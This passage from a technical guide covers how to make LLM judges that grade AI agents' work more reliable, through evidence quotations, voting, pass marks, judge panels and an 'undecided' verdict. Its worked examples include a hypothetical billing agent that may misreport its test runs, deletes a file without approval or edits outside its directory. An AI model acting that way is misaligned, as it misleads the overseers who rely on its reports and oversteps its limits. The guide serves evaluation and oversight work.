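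Sufficiency is even harder to judge. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), language models assessed whether extracts from human-rights cases were sufficient to support an outcome. Their agreement with a legal expert was at best fair (kappa between 0.2 and 0.4), and the sample of 30 documents was too small to make even that result reliable. A team can ask a second judge whether each quotation is sufficient, but it has to test that judge against human labels too. Where possible, it is better to check part of the question with code. In the fourth row, for instance, a program can compare the line numbers of the test run and the last edit.

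### RULERS: locked rubrics, quotations and calibration

The most detailed test of an evidence requirement comes from essay and text scoring. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) built RULERS, a three-stage system described in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*.

In the first stage, a model turns a human rubric into a fixed set of traits, 20 checklist items, descriptions of the score levels and rules for evidence. The system stores the result with a hash, a short code that reveals any later change, and uses the same version for every text.

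In the second, the judge rates each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and supplies quotations, which a program compares with the numbered sentences of the text. The ratings for a trait are combined as follows:

*trait level = sum of the item ratings ÷ (2 × number of items)*

Ratings of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 give 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6, which is 4 on a scale from 1 to 6 (1 + 0.6 × 5).

The third stage calibrates the result on 200 human-scored texts. A regression predicts the human score from the trait scores and a few other signals, and a second step adjusts the predictions to match the distribution of the human scores.

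Hong and colleagues tested RULERS on argumentative essays (ASAP 2.0), essays by learners of English (DREsS), summaries (SummHF) and short texts generated from structured data (WebNLG). The test sets ranged from 611 to 7,421 texts. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3.1 models, all of which are now old. The researchers measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. RULERS beat all four baselines in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and judge. The baselines were direct scoring, separate trait scores, a method that first extracts relevant components, and the CheckEval checklist.

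The next table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, including the version of RULERS that neither requires nor checks quotations. The ± values are standard errors.

| Dataset | Direct score | Direct score, calibrated | RULERS without evidence | Full RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.683 ± 0.041 | 0.708 ± 0.006 |
| DREsS | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.509 ± 0.022 | 0.529 ± 0.020 |
| SummHF | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.374 ± 0.026 | 0.398 ± 0.031 |
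| WebNLG | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.561 ± 0.032 | 0.614 ± 0.029 |

The evidence requirement added 0.02 to 0.05. On every dataset, it added less than locking the rubric or matching the score distribution did. The gains were also within about 1.2 standard errors of zero, if the two versions' errors are independent. A text-by-text comparison might be more sensitive, but Hong and colleagues don't report one. All four differences are positive, so a small gain in accuracy is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

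Most of the advantage over direct scoring must therefore come from elsewhere. Calibration explains some of it, as the third column shows. Text length may explain more. In the worked essay example, the regression receives the essay's length along with the trait scores, while the calibrated baselines used only their final scores. Human graders often give longer essays higher marks, and the largest gaps are on the two essay datasets.

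RULERS also enforces evidence less strictly than the five-step procedure does. Its prompt asks for the ratings before the quotations, so the judge can choose a quotation to fit a rating it has already given. An invalid quotation is treated as a warning and doesn't cancel the rating. The result is weak evidence of how many false passes a team would avoid by rejecting passes with invalid quotations, and no evidence about long agent logs. The full system used 2.2 to 3.8 times as many tokens as direct scoring.

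DeCE, the legal judge with separate precision and recall checks, offers even less evidence on this point. Chen and colleagues group it with RULERS as a method that anchors verdicts in evidence. DeCE compares each factual element of an answer with the reference answer, but *Thomson* compares only the complete method with other judges and doesn't test a version without that step. DeCE's better agreement with experts may come entirely from checking precision and recall separately.

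### Criteria that one quotation cannot settle

A short quotation works best for criteria that require something to have happened. RULERS also accommodates other criteria. Of the 20 checklist items it derived for ASAP 2.0, about six called for a single sentence as evidence, seven for a paragraph, and seven for a statement about the whole essay with supporting passages. For impressions that no short quotation can justify, such as general readability, RULERS keeps the rating but lowers the confidence or flags the text for human review.

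"The agent never deleted a file" is harder to support with a quotation, because no single line in a log can show that no deletion occurred. It makes sense to reverse the requirement, so that a fail needs a quotation showing the deletion and a pass needs a complete search. A program should do the search. It can list every deletion command and compare the files before and after the run, since a script may delete files without an obvious command. For a pass, the judge then cites the search and its scope, for example "no deletion commands in 812 lines, and every original file still exists".

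Even a verdict that cites evidence can be wrong if the records are wrong. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) had two judges use a registry of amendments to check whether answers cited current clauses. When the registry wrongly marked a current clause as replaced, Qwen 2.5 14B raised false alarms on all nine correct answers, up from six without a registry, and Gemma on eight, up from four. In another test with a faulty registry, the judges caught somewhat more outdated clauses when the note read "no amendment recorded" than when it declared the clause to be in force (16% versus 7% for Qwen, 41% versus 31% for Gemma). This test covered only nine clauses, and false alarms also rose, but the more cautious wording describes an empty search more accurately.

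Other criteria need several passages from across the log. To show that the user approved each deletion, the judge has to quote an approval and a later deletion for every file. A program can count the deletions and reject a pass that quotes too few pairs. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, similarly distinguishes failures visible in a single turn from those that require tracking state across turns.

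Selecting passages for the judge in advance reduces how much it has to read but can leave out evidence. Kumar and colleagues showed a judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. It still found 98% as many errors as with the full source, but its false complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When they removed those sentences and kept the rest, false complaints nearly tripled. An automatic search is therefore good for suggesting passages, but a judge should have access to the whole log before it concludes that evidence is missing.

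Having the judge summarise the source before judging is less promising. On long documents, where access to the source had barely helped, this lowered accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, even though the summaries were mostly faithful.

### True quotations and wrong conclusions

A judge can also quote accurately and draw the wrong conclusion because it ignores evidence on the other side. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of the claim that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence contained a general refutation for healthy people and a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by patients with lung disease. The dataset labels the claim "conflicting", but a panel of judges returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96. A quotation from the refutation would have passed any check that the quoted text exists and is relevant.

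An obvious improvement is to require the judge to also cite the strongest evidence against its verdict. Xu tested a similar method. In the first call, the judge listed the evidence for and against a claim. In the second, it saw the claim, the evidence and its own list, and gave a verdict. The table compares this method with an ordinary single call.

| Judge | One-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, before → after | False "conflicting" verdicts on one-sided claims, before → after |
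|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% → 18.0% | 9.0% → 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.2% → 22.1% | 5.1% → 8.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.3% → 38.9% | 4.0% → 4.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.6% → 25.0% | 18.0% → 13.0% |

The reductions for the first three judges are statistically significant, but so is the rise in false "conflicting" verdicts for GPT-5.6 Terra. That judge mostly called evidence conflicting more often, whether or not it was. Only gpt-oss-120b improved without a measurable drawback.

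These error rates depend on the dataset's labels, which are uncertain. When two reviewers assessed 20 of the claims, they never both judged the same claim to be conflicting.

### Do the written reasons drive the verdict?

Xu's experiment also shows that a judge can list evidence on both sides and still give a one-sided verdict. After listing the evidence, GPT-5.6 Terra gave 27 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, and in 18 of these cases its own list included evidence for the other side. For Claude Sonnet 5, it was 23 of 33. The lists may still have influenced the verdicts, since a judge may reasonably decide that a strong point outweighs two weak objections. But even a complete and accurate list doesn't guarantee a verdict that takes all the evidence into account.

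The order of the output matters too. When gpt-oss-120b wrote its reasoning before its verdict, the verdict it gave had a probability of at least 0.99998 in all 279 replies, so the reasoning had already settled the verdict before the model stated it. The model therefore did not choose its verdict only after finishing its reasons, but it may have decided in the first sentence and written the rest to justify that decision.

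One can test a judge by changing something irrelevant and checking whether its verdict and justification change too. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, did this with pairs of summaries that differed only in wording. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older extraction program. The judges first saw the labels swapped and were then given the correct ones. Since the texts stayed the same, the judges had no good reason to change their verdicts.

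Five small open models changed their verdicts in 76–85% of cases when they gave a brief explanation with each verdict. The rate was almost the same, 76–82%, when they reasoned through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. It fell to 5–22% under Proof-Before-Preference, a procedure in which the judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with exact quotations and no verdict. The judge then scored the summaries using only those notes, which it could no longer edit.

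The explanations in the first two conditions clearly did not reflect everything that drove the verdicts, because the labels had a large effect. The cause of the improvement is harder to identify. Part of the stability is built into the procedure, because a judge that isn't allowed to add evidence has little basis for changing its verdict. Tapwal and colleagues also didn't test locked notes without quotations, report confidence intervals or measure whether verdicts on unequal summaries became more accurate. Their result is a good reason to collect evidence before the verdict and keep it fixed, but it doesn't show that the quotations caused the improvement.

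A team can check the billing judge with the removed-evidence probe described earlier by removing the test run that the judge quoted. If the judge still passes the criterion and cites a different quotation, its verdict didn't depend on the first one. A later section covers a weaker check, which compares each written critique with its verdict.

### Effects on false fails and on stability

Requiring a citation for a verdict should make a judge give that verdict less often, both when it is wrong and when it is right. Kumar and colleagues made the closest measurement, but they required citations for complaints instead of passes. They numbered the source sentences and had the judge cite one for each defect. False complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer (14%), while the share of real errors found fell by only 0.5 percentage points. If passes behave the same way, requiring quotations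 for them would prevent some false passes while adding a few false fails. But a pass can be harder to support than a complaint, because one counterexample is enough to justify a complaint.

None of these studies counted false fails with and without a quotation requirement for passes, but there are signs that the requirement could add many for some criteria. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists reasons why judges wrongly fail agents that operate phones. Some actions leave no visible trace, such as a setting that changes internally. In other cases, the final state is consistent with an irreversible action, but nothing on the screen explicitly confirms it. A strict evidence rule would turn more such cases into fails, unless the team supplies better records or allows the judge to return undecided.

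Misquotation adds to the problem. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 5% of compliant outputs on each criterion and gives an invalid quotation for 4% of its correct passes. If the program counts those as fails, the false-fail rate becomes:

*0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.088*

With five essential criteria and independent errors, the share of flawless outputs that pass drops from 77% to 63%. One retry recovers nearly all of the lost passes if misquotations are random, but it doesn't help when the evidence is hard to quote. This is another reason to record rejected passes separately from fails.

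The effect of the quotation requirement on stability is unknown. RULERS stayed fairly stable when Hong and colleagues reversed or paraphrased its rubric, but they tested only the whole system, and the locked rubric and calibration are more likely causes than the quotations. Tapwal's stable results also came from the complete procedure of quoting, locking and scoring. Neither study compared rerun flip rates with and without quotations.

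Requiring cited evidence could lower or raise a judge's flip rate. Having to find a passage may keep the judge from guessing differently on each run, but rejecting passes with incorrect quotations can create new flips. If a judge passes an item on every run but quotes correctly in only 90% of them, its flip rate rises from 0% to 18% when rejected passes count as a separate outcome. One independent retry would reduce that to about 2%. A team that adds the requirement should therefore rerun the judge with and without it on the same labeled items, and count verdict changes separately from failed quotations.

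## Threshold flips: pass marks and repeated judgments

A judge that has all the evidence can still change its verdict between runs if the output's score is close to the pass mark. Suppose a judge scores agents' reports from 1 to 10 for completeness, and any report that gets at least 7 passes. Over repeated runs, the judge gives a report its usual score 40% of the time, one point less 30%, and one point more 30%.

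| Usual score | Scores over repeated runs | Chance of a pass | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4, 5 or 6 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 5, 6 or 7 | 30% | 42% |
| 7 | 6, 7 or 8 | 70% | 42% |
| 8 | 7, 8 or 9 | 100% | 0% |

The scores are equally noisy in all four rows, but only reports that usually get a 6 or 7 ever flip. If a quarter of all reports are in that range, the overall flip rate is about 10%.

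Scores for the same answer can realistically vary by about a point. In Yagubyan's repeated scoring on a ten-point scale, they had a standard deviation of 0.60, which gives a single score a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points. The answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room for higher scores, so scores around 7 may vary more.

### Noise, wording and borderline criteria

A flip near the pass mark can come from sampling noise, from the wording of the prompt, or from a criterion that doesn't settle the case. If a harmless rewording causes flips beyond the noise floor, those extra flips are due to the wording. If people who know the rubric also disagree about an output, the criterion is probably borderline.

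Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, made these comparisons for judges that apply a written policy to decide whether an agent behaved safely. They ran each prompt three times at temperature zero, then rewrote the policy without changing its meaning. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite was equivalent. One type of rewrite only moved the exceptions to the front.

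| Judge | Flips on identical prompts | Extra flips, all equivalent rewrites (points) | Extra flips, exceptions moved (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 | −0.8 |

GPT-5.4-mini's flips are mostly noise, which repeated runs can reduce. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash almost always give the same verdict when a prompt is repeated, so rerunning the same prompt would make them look reliable and miss their sensitivity to wording. Ambiguous cases don't explain that sensitivity, because rewording still added 2.7 to 6.5 points to the four smaller judges' flip rates on cases where the benchmark's strict and lenient human labels agree.

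Borderline criteria often produce flips that cluster at one boundary between verdicts. Smyth and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 classify 774 agent reports on incomplete file reviews, eight times each. All eight verdicts agreed for 705 reports. In 43 of the other 69, the verdicts split over whether the agent had claimed a complete review or had merely failed to mention the gap. A clearer definition of what counts as claiming a complete review would probably prevent many of these flips.

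Judges can also agree on a case that the rubric leaves open. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions. Some answers reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the decisive section of the law. The official grading rules don't specify how many points to deduct for that omission. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of ten, while the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 LLM judges, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, and none consistently matched the third examiner. The judges were classified on only three answers, but the result shows why agreement among judges is poor evidence that a criterion is clear. Someone has to decide how many points to deduct for the omission and write that into the rubric.

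### How voting changes the flip rate

Suppose a judge passes an item with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. Two runs disagree if the first passes the item and the second fails it, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), or if the reverse happens, which has the same probability. Adding the two gives the formula used earlier:

*flip rate = 2p(1 − p)*

For the report that usually scores 7, *p* is 0.7 and the flip rate is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%.

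If the team takes the majority of *n* runs, where *n* is odd, the chance that the vote passes the item is:

*P = the sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for every k above n ÷ 2*

Here *k* is the number of runs that pass the item, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. With five runs and a *p* of 0.7, the chances of three, four and five passes are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so *P* is 0.837. Two separate votes of five then disagree with probability 2*P*(1 − *P*), or 27%.

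| Chance of a pass in one run | One run | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 46% | 43% | 37% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 34% | 27% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 19% | 11% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 5% | 2% | under 0.1% |

Voting reduces flips fastest on items where the judge gives one verdict much more often than the other. When the probability of a pass on each run is 0.5, voting never helps, because either verdict is equally likely to win however many runs there are.

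The flip rate is the same whether the judge's more common verdict is right or wrong. When it is wrong, voting makes the judge more stable but less accurate. If the report with a *p* of 0.7 should fail, one run is right 30% of the time, a majority of five runs 16%, and a majority of eleven 8%.

### How many repeats a judge needs

Yagubyan tested how many judgments a vote needs to match the majority of all fifty runs. A single judgment matched it 86.6% of the time. On average, votes of three judgments reached 90% and votes of eleven reached 95%. On the 14 questions where few verdicts differed from the majority, three judgments were enough for 95%. On the other 15, reaching 90% took fifteen judgments, and fifty were not enough for 95%.

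The hard group needs so many runs because a few of its questions split almost evenly. On GPT-4o-mini's least stable question, 46% of the verdicts went against the majority. If the verdicts were split 54 to 46 between two outcomes, a majority vote would need over 400 runs to favour the same side 95% of the time. Treating such a question as undecided, a verdict covered in the next section, takes fewer runs.

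These figures measure stability, because they compare the judge's verdicts with its own majority verdict. Yagubyan calls departures from that majority "incorrect outcomes", but the study has no correct labels. The order of the two answers also varied at random between runs, so some of the flips may reflect position bias instead of sampling noise. Both judges are from OpenAI. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so an ordinary set of outputs may need fewer repeats.

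Lowering the temperature to zero takes less compute than voting, but it removed only some of the flips for these two judges. It also hides close calls. A judge that returns only a verdict and assigns a pass 51% probability will nearly always pass the item at temperature zero.

Neither method removes the effect of wording. Yagubyan ran ten questions twenty times per judge with a second prompt, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The second prompt also included step-by-step instructions, and some majorities on close questions may have changed by chance, so 25% probably overestimates the effect of wording alone.

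Peng and colleagues used the human labels in RuVerBench to measure how voting affects accuracy. Majority votes improved six judges' accuracy, slightly on research reports and more on the long transcripts of coding agents. Nearly all the improvement came within three to five votes. The remaining errors were mostly ones the judge made consistently, which more votes cannot correct.

### Stable verdicts, uncertain accuracy

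Some judges are so consistent across runs that voting would change few of their verdicts. Tkachenko and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to judge responses against single yes-or-no criteria. Its verdicts over eight runs agreed on 97.2% of criteria, with an average kappa of 0.943 between runs. But its kappa with expert labels on more than 3,400 response-criterion pairs was only 0.581, and voting would leave most of that disagreement in place. Some of the criteria are hard to apply, so judge error may not explain all of the disagreement. On a subset of 367, people without the relevant expertise reached a kappa of only 0.281 with the experts, compared with 0.455 for GPT-5 mini.

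A judge may repeat its verdict but give a different reason each time. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four judges apply yes-or-no checklists to 320 performance reviews and career statements based on invented employees. Each judge assessed every text 90 times at temperature zero, for a total of 115,200 judgments. Verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time on average. The study also compared the evidence cited in the written justifications, such as a number or phrase. When judges checked a 200-word limit, the most common word count appeared in only 19% of a text's justifications. When they checked whether a particular phrase was present, the evidence matched 99% of the time.

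A threshold can hide the inconsistency in the word counts. A judge that counts 185 words on one run and 192 on the next will pass the text both times, but the same variation could flip its verdict on a text of 198 words. A test set with few texts near the limit will therefore make the judge look more reliable than it is. A program can count the words exactly, and Shergadwala recommends using code for every criterion that code can check.

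Varying reasons are less worrying for subjective criteria. Judges cited different words as proof that a career statement was "action-oriented", and all of those words may have been good examples. The study has no reference labels, so it doesn't show how many of the stable verdicts were wrong.

### Panels of different judges

A team can add other judges if one judge repeats its own mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch combined GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash into a jury, using their median score, or their majority verdict on yes-or-no criteria. On nine human-labeled datasets, the jury never beat the most accurate single judge. It tied on one dataset and trailed by up to 12.8 points on the others, with the largest gap on essays by learners of English. This comparison favours the single judge, because the researchers chose the best one using the same results. A team that doesn't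 know which judge is best may still do better with a jury than with one judge picked at random.

The jury did poorly because its members often made the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch also collected 84 of the most confident errors by Jev, a classifier in their study. The jury gave the same wrong answer on 82 of them. Individually, the LLM judges' verdicts on these errors matched Jev's answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent.

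Some of the labels may be doubtful. Of the 72 errors with several human ratings, 62 are on items where the raters disagreed. But doubtful labels can't explain why the LLM judges repeated Jev's confident errors on a set of medical conversations. They did so in 32 of 36 verdicts, against an expected 10, and the physicians who labeled those conversations were unanimous on 11 of the 12 errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reached a similar conclusion on four datasets.

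The panels in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gained little or nothing over their best member, and some did worse. Even with access to the correct labels, the paper's weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panels' accuracy and the accuracy expected if the judges' errors were independent. Voting rules can also differ, and some production panels flag an output only when every judge fails it.

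### Changing the scale or the pass mark

Replacing a score with separate pass-or-fail criteria removes the numerical cut-off from each judgment, but a cut-off returns if a team adds up the verdicts and requires, say, eight passes out of ten. The high rerun agreement on yes-or-no criteria in the studies by Tkachenko and Shergadwala is encouraging, but neither study had the judges score the same outputs on a scale, so neither shows that the format caused the stability. Criteria that combine several conditions may be less stable. On one such criterion in Shergadwala's study, agreement among the smallest judge's reruns fell to 88.6%.

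A team that needs a scale can describe what earns each score, and most importantly what separates a fail from a pass. For the completeness score, a 6 might mean that the report admits every failure, and a 7 that it also names the failing tests. Choi and colleagues found that more detailed instructions tended to make scores depend less on the version of the prompt. Moving from three to five points modestly improved how well scores reflected real differences, but seven points brought no consistent further gain. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which covers six benchmarks, judges agreed with people most on a scale from 0 to 5 and least on one from 0 to 10. Neither result is about flips at a pass mark, but together they give little reason to prefer a ten-point scale.

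A third option is to use the probabilities behind the verdict. Some providers return the probability of each possible next token, from which *Auditing the Judge* (2026) calculates:

*probability of yes = total for tokens that mean yes ÷ total for tokens that mean yes or no*

The probability a judge assigns to a pass distinguishes a pass at 0.51 from one at 0.99, which a bare verdict does not. Scores can likewise be averaged, with each weighted by its probability. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), this average was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons.

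The method works less well if the judge reasons first, because the reasoning may settle the verdict before the judge states it, as it did for gpt-oss-120b. Averaging over several runs with reasoning avoids this but takes as much compute as voting. Judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons that used the weighted average, but reasoning clearly helped the judges in RubricEval, so a team should test both.

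Averaging also changes where the borderline lies. For the report that usually scores 7, five runs can produce very different flip rates:

| Rule | Chance of a pass | Chance that two decisions disagree |
|---|---|---|
| One score, at least 7 | 70% | 42% |
| Majority of five scores, each at least 7 | 84% | 27% |
| Average of five scores, at least 7 | 61% | 48% |
| Average of five scores, at least 6.5 | 93% | 14% |

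With whole-number scores, the boundary lies between 6 and 7. An average can fall between whole numbers, so keeping the mark at 7 puts this report exactly on the boundary and makes its verdict less stable than one from a single judgment. With the mark at 6.5, the verdict from averaging five scores is as stable as a majority vote of eleven, because averaging also takes into account how far each score is from the mark.

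Moving the pass mark reduces flips only if fewer outputs score near the new mark, because the scores stay just as noisy. It also trades false passes against false fails. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), with a pass mark of 0.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed none of 111 unacceptable code merges, but only 117 of 181 acceptable ones. A lower mark might pass some of the other 64, but also some unacceptable merges. Even at 0.5, the true false-pass rate could be nearly 3%, because the sample had only 111 unacceptable merges.

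A pass mark that suits human scores may be too low for a judge's scores. Zhu notes that more responses reach a given pass mark on judge scores than on correct labels. At the error rates in that study (10.4% of absent claims accepted and 0.1% of present ones rejected), an answer that meets seven of ten checklist lines would reach a pass mark of eight about 28% of the time, if the errors are independent. The team should set the pass mark using the judge's own scores on labeled outputs.

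Stricter or more lenient wording can shift a judge's effective pass mark even when the numeric threshold stays the same. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, and 515 of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe. The effect on accuracy is harder to predict than the direction of the changes. Peng and colleagues compared their standard prompt with a strict one, which required a criterion to be met explicitly and completely, and a flexible one, which accepted equivalent wording. On coding transcripts, the strict prompt raised balanced accuracy by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 8.5 for GPT-OSS-120B, but lowered it by 9.2 for Kimi K2.6. The flexible prompt lowered it by 8.1 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash. On research reports, no change exceeded four points.

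Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to the prompt, but Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six on coding transcripts and had the second-largest change. Another possible explanation is that strict wording helps judges that accept partial evidence and hurts those that are already too strict. The test used the same small part of the benchmark as the test of shared calls, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain.

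### Where to spend the extra runs

Repeating only the borderline judgments avoids most of the extra calls. In the worked case, a report that usually scores 6 or 7 can get anything from 5 to 8 on its first run, so the team should repeat every judgment in that range. If 40 of 100 reports fall there and each gets four more runs, the total is 260 calls instead of the 500 needed to run every report five times, and the verdicts are just as stable. Reports whose verdicts still split almost evenly should go to a person. If many of them concern the same criterion, that criterion needs rewriting.

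Repetition is less useful for ranking models. In ten reruns with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, Ayyagari found that no model's overall win or loss against the baseline changed, even though individual verdicts did. Many neighbouring positions on the leaderboards were still too close to separate, mainly because the benchmarks have too few prompts. Judging more prompts would help separate these models more than judging the same prompts again.

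To check whether voting can improve accuracy, a team can run the judge five times on its labeled sample and count the errors that recur in at least three runs. A majority vote would not fix those errors. Of the three judges that assessed the billing report at the start, voting would correct judge C, which was right in four of five runs, but not judge A, which passed the report every time.

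## A third verdict for cases the judge cannot settle

A judge that can only answer pass or fail has to guess when evidence is missing or a criterion has two reasonable readings. A majority vote just picks the more frequent guess. A tri-state verdict adds a third answer, undecided, for these cases.

### Missing evidence and ambiguous criteria

Suppose the logging software saves only the first 800 lines of the billing agent's session, and the log ends just after the agent's last edit. One criterion requires the agent to have run the full test suite after its last code edit, and the agent reports that the suite passed. The judge has only the agent's word to support a pass, and it can't justify a fail because the missing lines may include the test run. It should return "undecided" until someone recovers the rest of the log.

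In another session, the log is complete. The agent creates a temporary file for its test amounts and deletes it a minute later without asking. The deletion criterion requires the user's approval for every deletion. The agent broke the criterion as written, but the developer may have meant to protect only files that existed before the agent started. More evidence wouldn't settle which reading is right, so the developer has to choose one and rewrite the criterion.

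The judge should give the reason for every undecided verdict, because missing evidence calls for a better log and an unclear criterion calls for a better criterion. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026), a test of AI agents that audit hospital records, makes the same distinction. One of its questions is whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. If the record contains no blood test from that period, the correct verdict is "Indeterminate: Lack of Data". If the patient is on long-term dialysis, the blood values exist but the usual thresholds don't apply, so the correct verdict is "Indeterminate: Medically Ambiguous".

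Partial compliance counts as a fail rather than as undecided. A report that names two of three failing tests fails the criterion "names every failing test", because the evidence is complete and the wording is clear. A team that wants to give partial credit should use a graded scale. A tie between two outputs also differs from undecided, because the judge has decided that they are equally good. An unreadable reply differs because it contains no verdict.

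Missing evidence means fail if the log is complete and undecided if the log is truncated. For example, if a complete log contains no test run, the agent didn't run the tests, but a truncated log may have lost the lines that showed the run. The judge can tell these cases apart only if the log has a marker where lines are missing.

### Letting the judge choose, or letting code decide

The judge can return the third verdict itself, or code can assign it when repeated runs disagree. For example, a team might run the judge five times, accept a verdict if at least four runs agree on it, and otherwise record "undecided".

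These methods catch different problems. A judge that relies on the agent's report may pass the truncated session in all five runs, leaving no split for the code to find. An explicit undecided option might help, as would the earlier rule that a pass needs a valid quotation from the log. With the temporary file, the judge may apply one reading in each run without flagging the other, so only a split between runs reveals the ambiguity. A team can use both methods, but this requires extra runs.

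### Combining three verdicts

A team can combine the verdicts on essential criteria using a rule from the mathematician Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic. The work fails if any criterion fails, is undecided if none fails but at least one is undecided, and passes otherwise. Liao and colleagues combined their verdicts on single rules in the same way. The team leaves out criteria that don't apply.

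The table applies the rule to both sessions and to a third, in which the log is truncated and the agent changed a file outside its directory. Comparing the files before and after each truncated session shows that the agent deleted none of the original files. In this example, the developer has decided to ignore temporary files when applying the deletion criterion to the truncated sessions.

| Essential criterion | Truncated log | Deleted temporary file | Truncated log and an outside change |
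|---|---|---|---|
| The rounding function returns the right amounts | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The agent ran the full suite after its last edit | Undecided | Pass | Undecided |
| The report admits any test failure | Undecided | Does not apply | Undecided |
| The user approved each deletion | Does not apply | Undecided | Does not apply |
| Every change is in the billing directory | Pass | Pass | Fail |
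| Overall | Undecided | Undecided | Fail |

The session with the outside change fails whatever the missing lines contain, so nobody needs to recover them to reach a verdict.

The disclosure criterion applies only if a test failed, and a truncated log doesn't show whether one did. According to the report, every test passed. The verdict is undecided because the report violated the criterion if a test failed, but the criterion doesn't apply if none did. If the report had disclosed a failure, it would have met the criterion either way, and the verdict would be pass.

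Kleene's rule can return undecided even when the overall verdict is certain, if two criteria depend on the same missing fact. Suppose the rubric also required the report to confirm a clean test run if no test failed, and the report doesn't mention tests. The report breaks one of the two criteria, since either a test failed or none did. But each criterion is undecided by itself, so the rule returns undecided instead of fail.

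Undecided verdicts also add up across criteria. If each of five essential criteria is independently undecided for 5% of outputs, about 23% of otherwise flawless outputs get an undecided overall verdict (1 − 0.95⁵). Counting them as passes would hide the missing evidence, and counting them as fails would reject good work.

### Instructions and scoring in Autorubric

The rubric-grading framework *Autorubric* has a built-in third verdict, CANNOT_ASSESS. Its default prompt defines this as "Insufficient evidence to determine (use rarely)" and gives missing attachments and garbled text as examples. The prompt also tells the judge not to use the verdict when the criterion is not met or when a reasonable inference is possible.

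The advice about inference is risky for agent logs because it could lead a judge to accept "all 42 tests pass" as proof. For the billing agent, a better instruction would be to return "undecided" when the visible log doesn't settle the criterion but the missing part could, and never to fill the gap from the agent's report.

The framework offers four ways to score a criterion that the judge couldn't assess. Suppose all six billing criteria apply, the judge cannot assess the test run, and everything else passes. With the earlier weights of 5 for each essential criterion and 1 for naming the failing tests, the scores are:

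| Option | Treatment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SKIP (default) | Leaves the criterion out of the points earned and the points available | 21 of 21, or 100% |
| PARTIAL | Gives part of the credit, here half | 23.5 of 26, or 90% |
| ZERO | Gives no credit | 21 of 26, or 81% |
| FAIL | Counts the criterion as failed | 21 of 26, or 81% |

Under SKIP, an agent isn't penalized for losing the log, so the default rewards agents that leave poor records. The score also jumps oddly, from zero when no criterion can be assessed to 100% when only one can be and it passes. PARTIAL makes missing evidence look like half-compliance. A single score also can't show whether an output is undecided or has a known fault, so a release gate should apply Kleene's rule to the individual verdicts and use the score only for tracking.

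### How often judges use the option

Judges may rarely use a third verdict even when it is available. Rao and Callison-Burch included CANNOT_ASSESS in their comparison of LLM judges and classifiers on human-labeled data. No judge ever chose it on the 1,225 text-criterion pairs in the two sets with yes-or-no checklists. Each of the three LLM judges was wrong on 20 to 30% of the pairs in each set, so they were not abstaining where they were likely to be wrong. However, perhaps few of these errors involved missing evidence, and misreading an answer gives a judge no reason to abstain.

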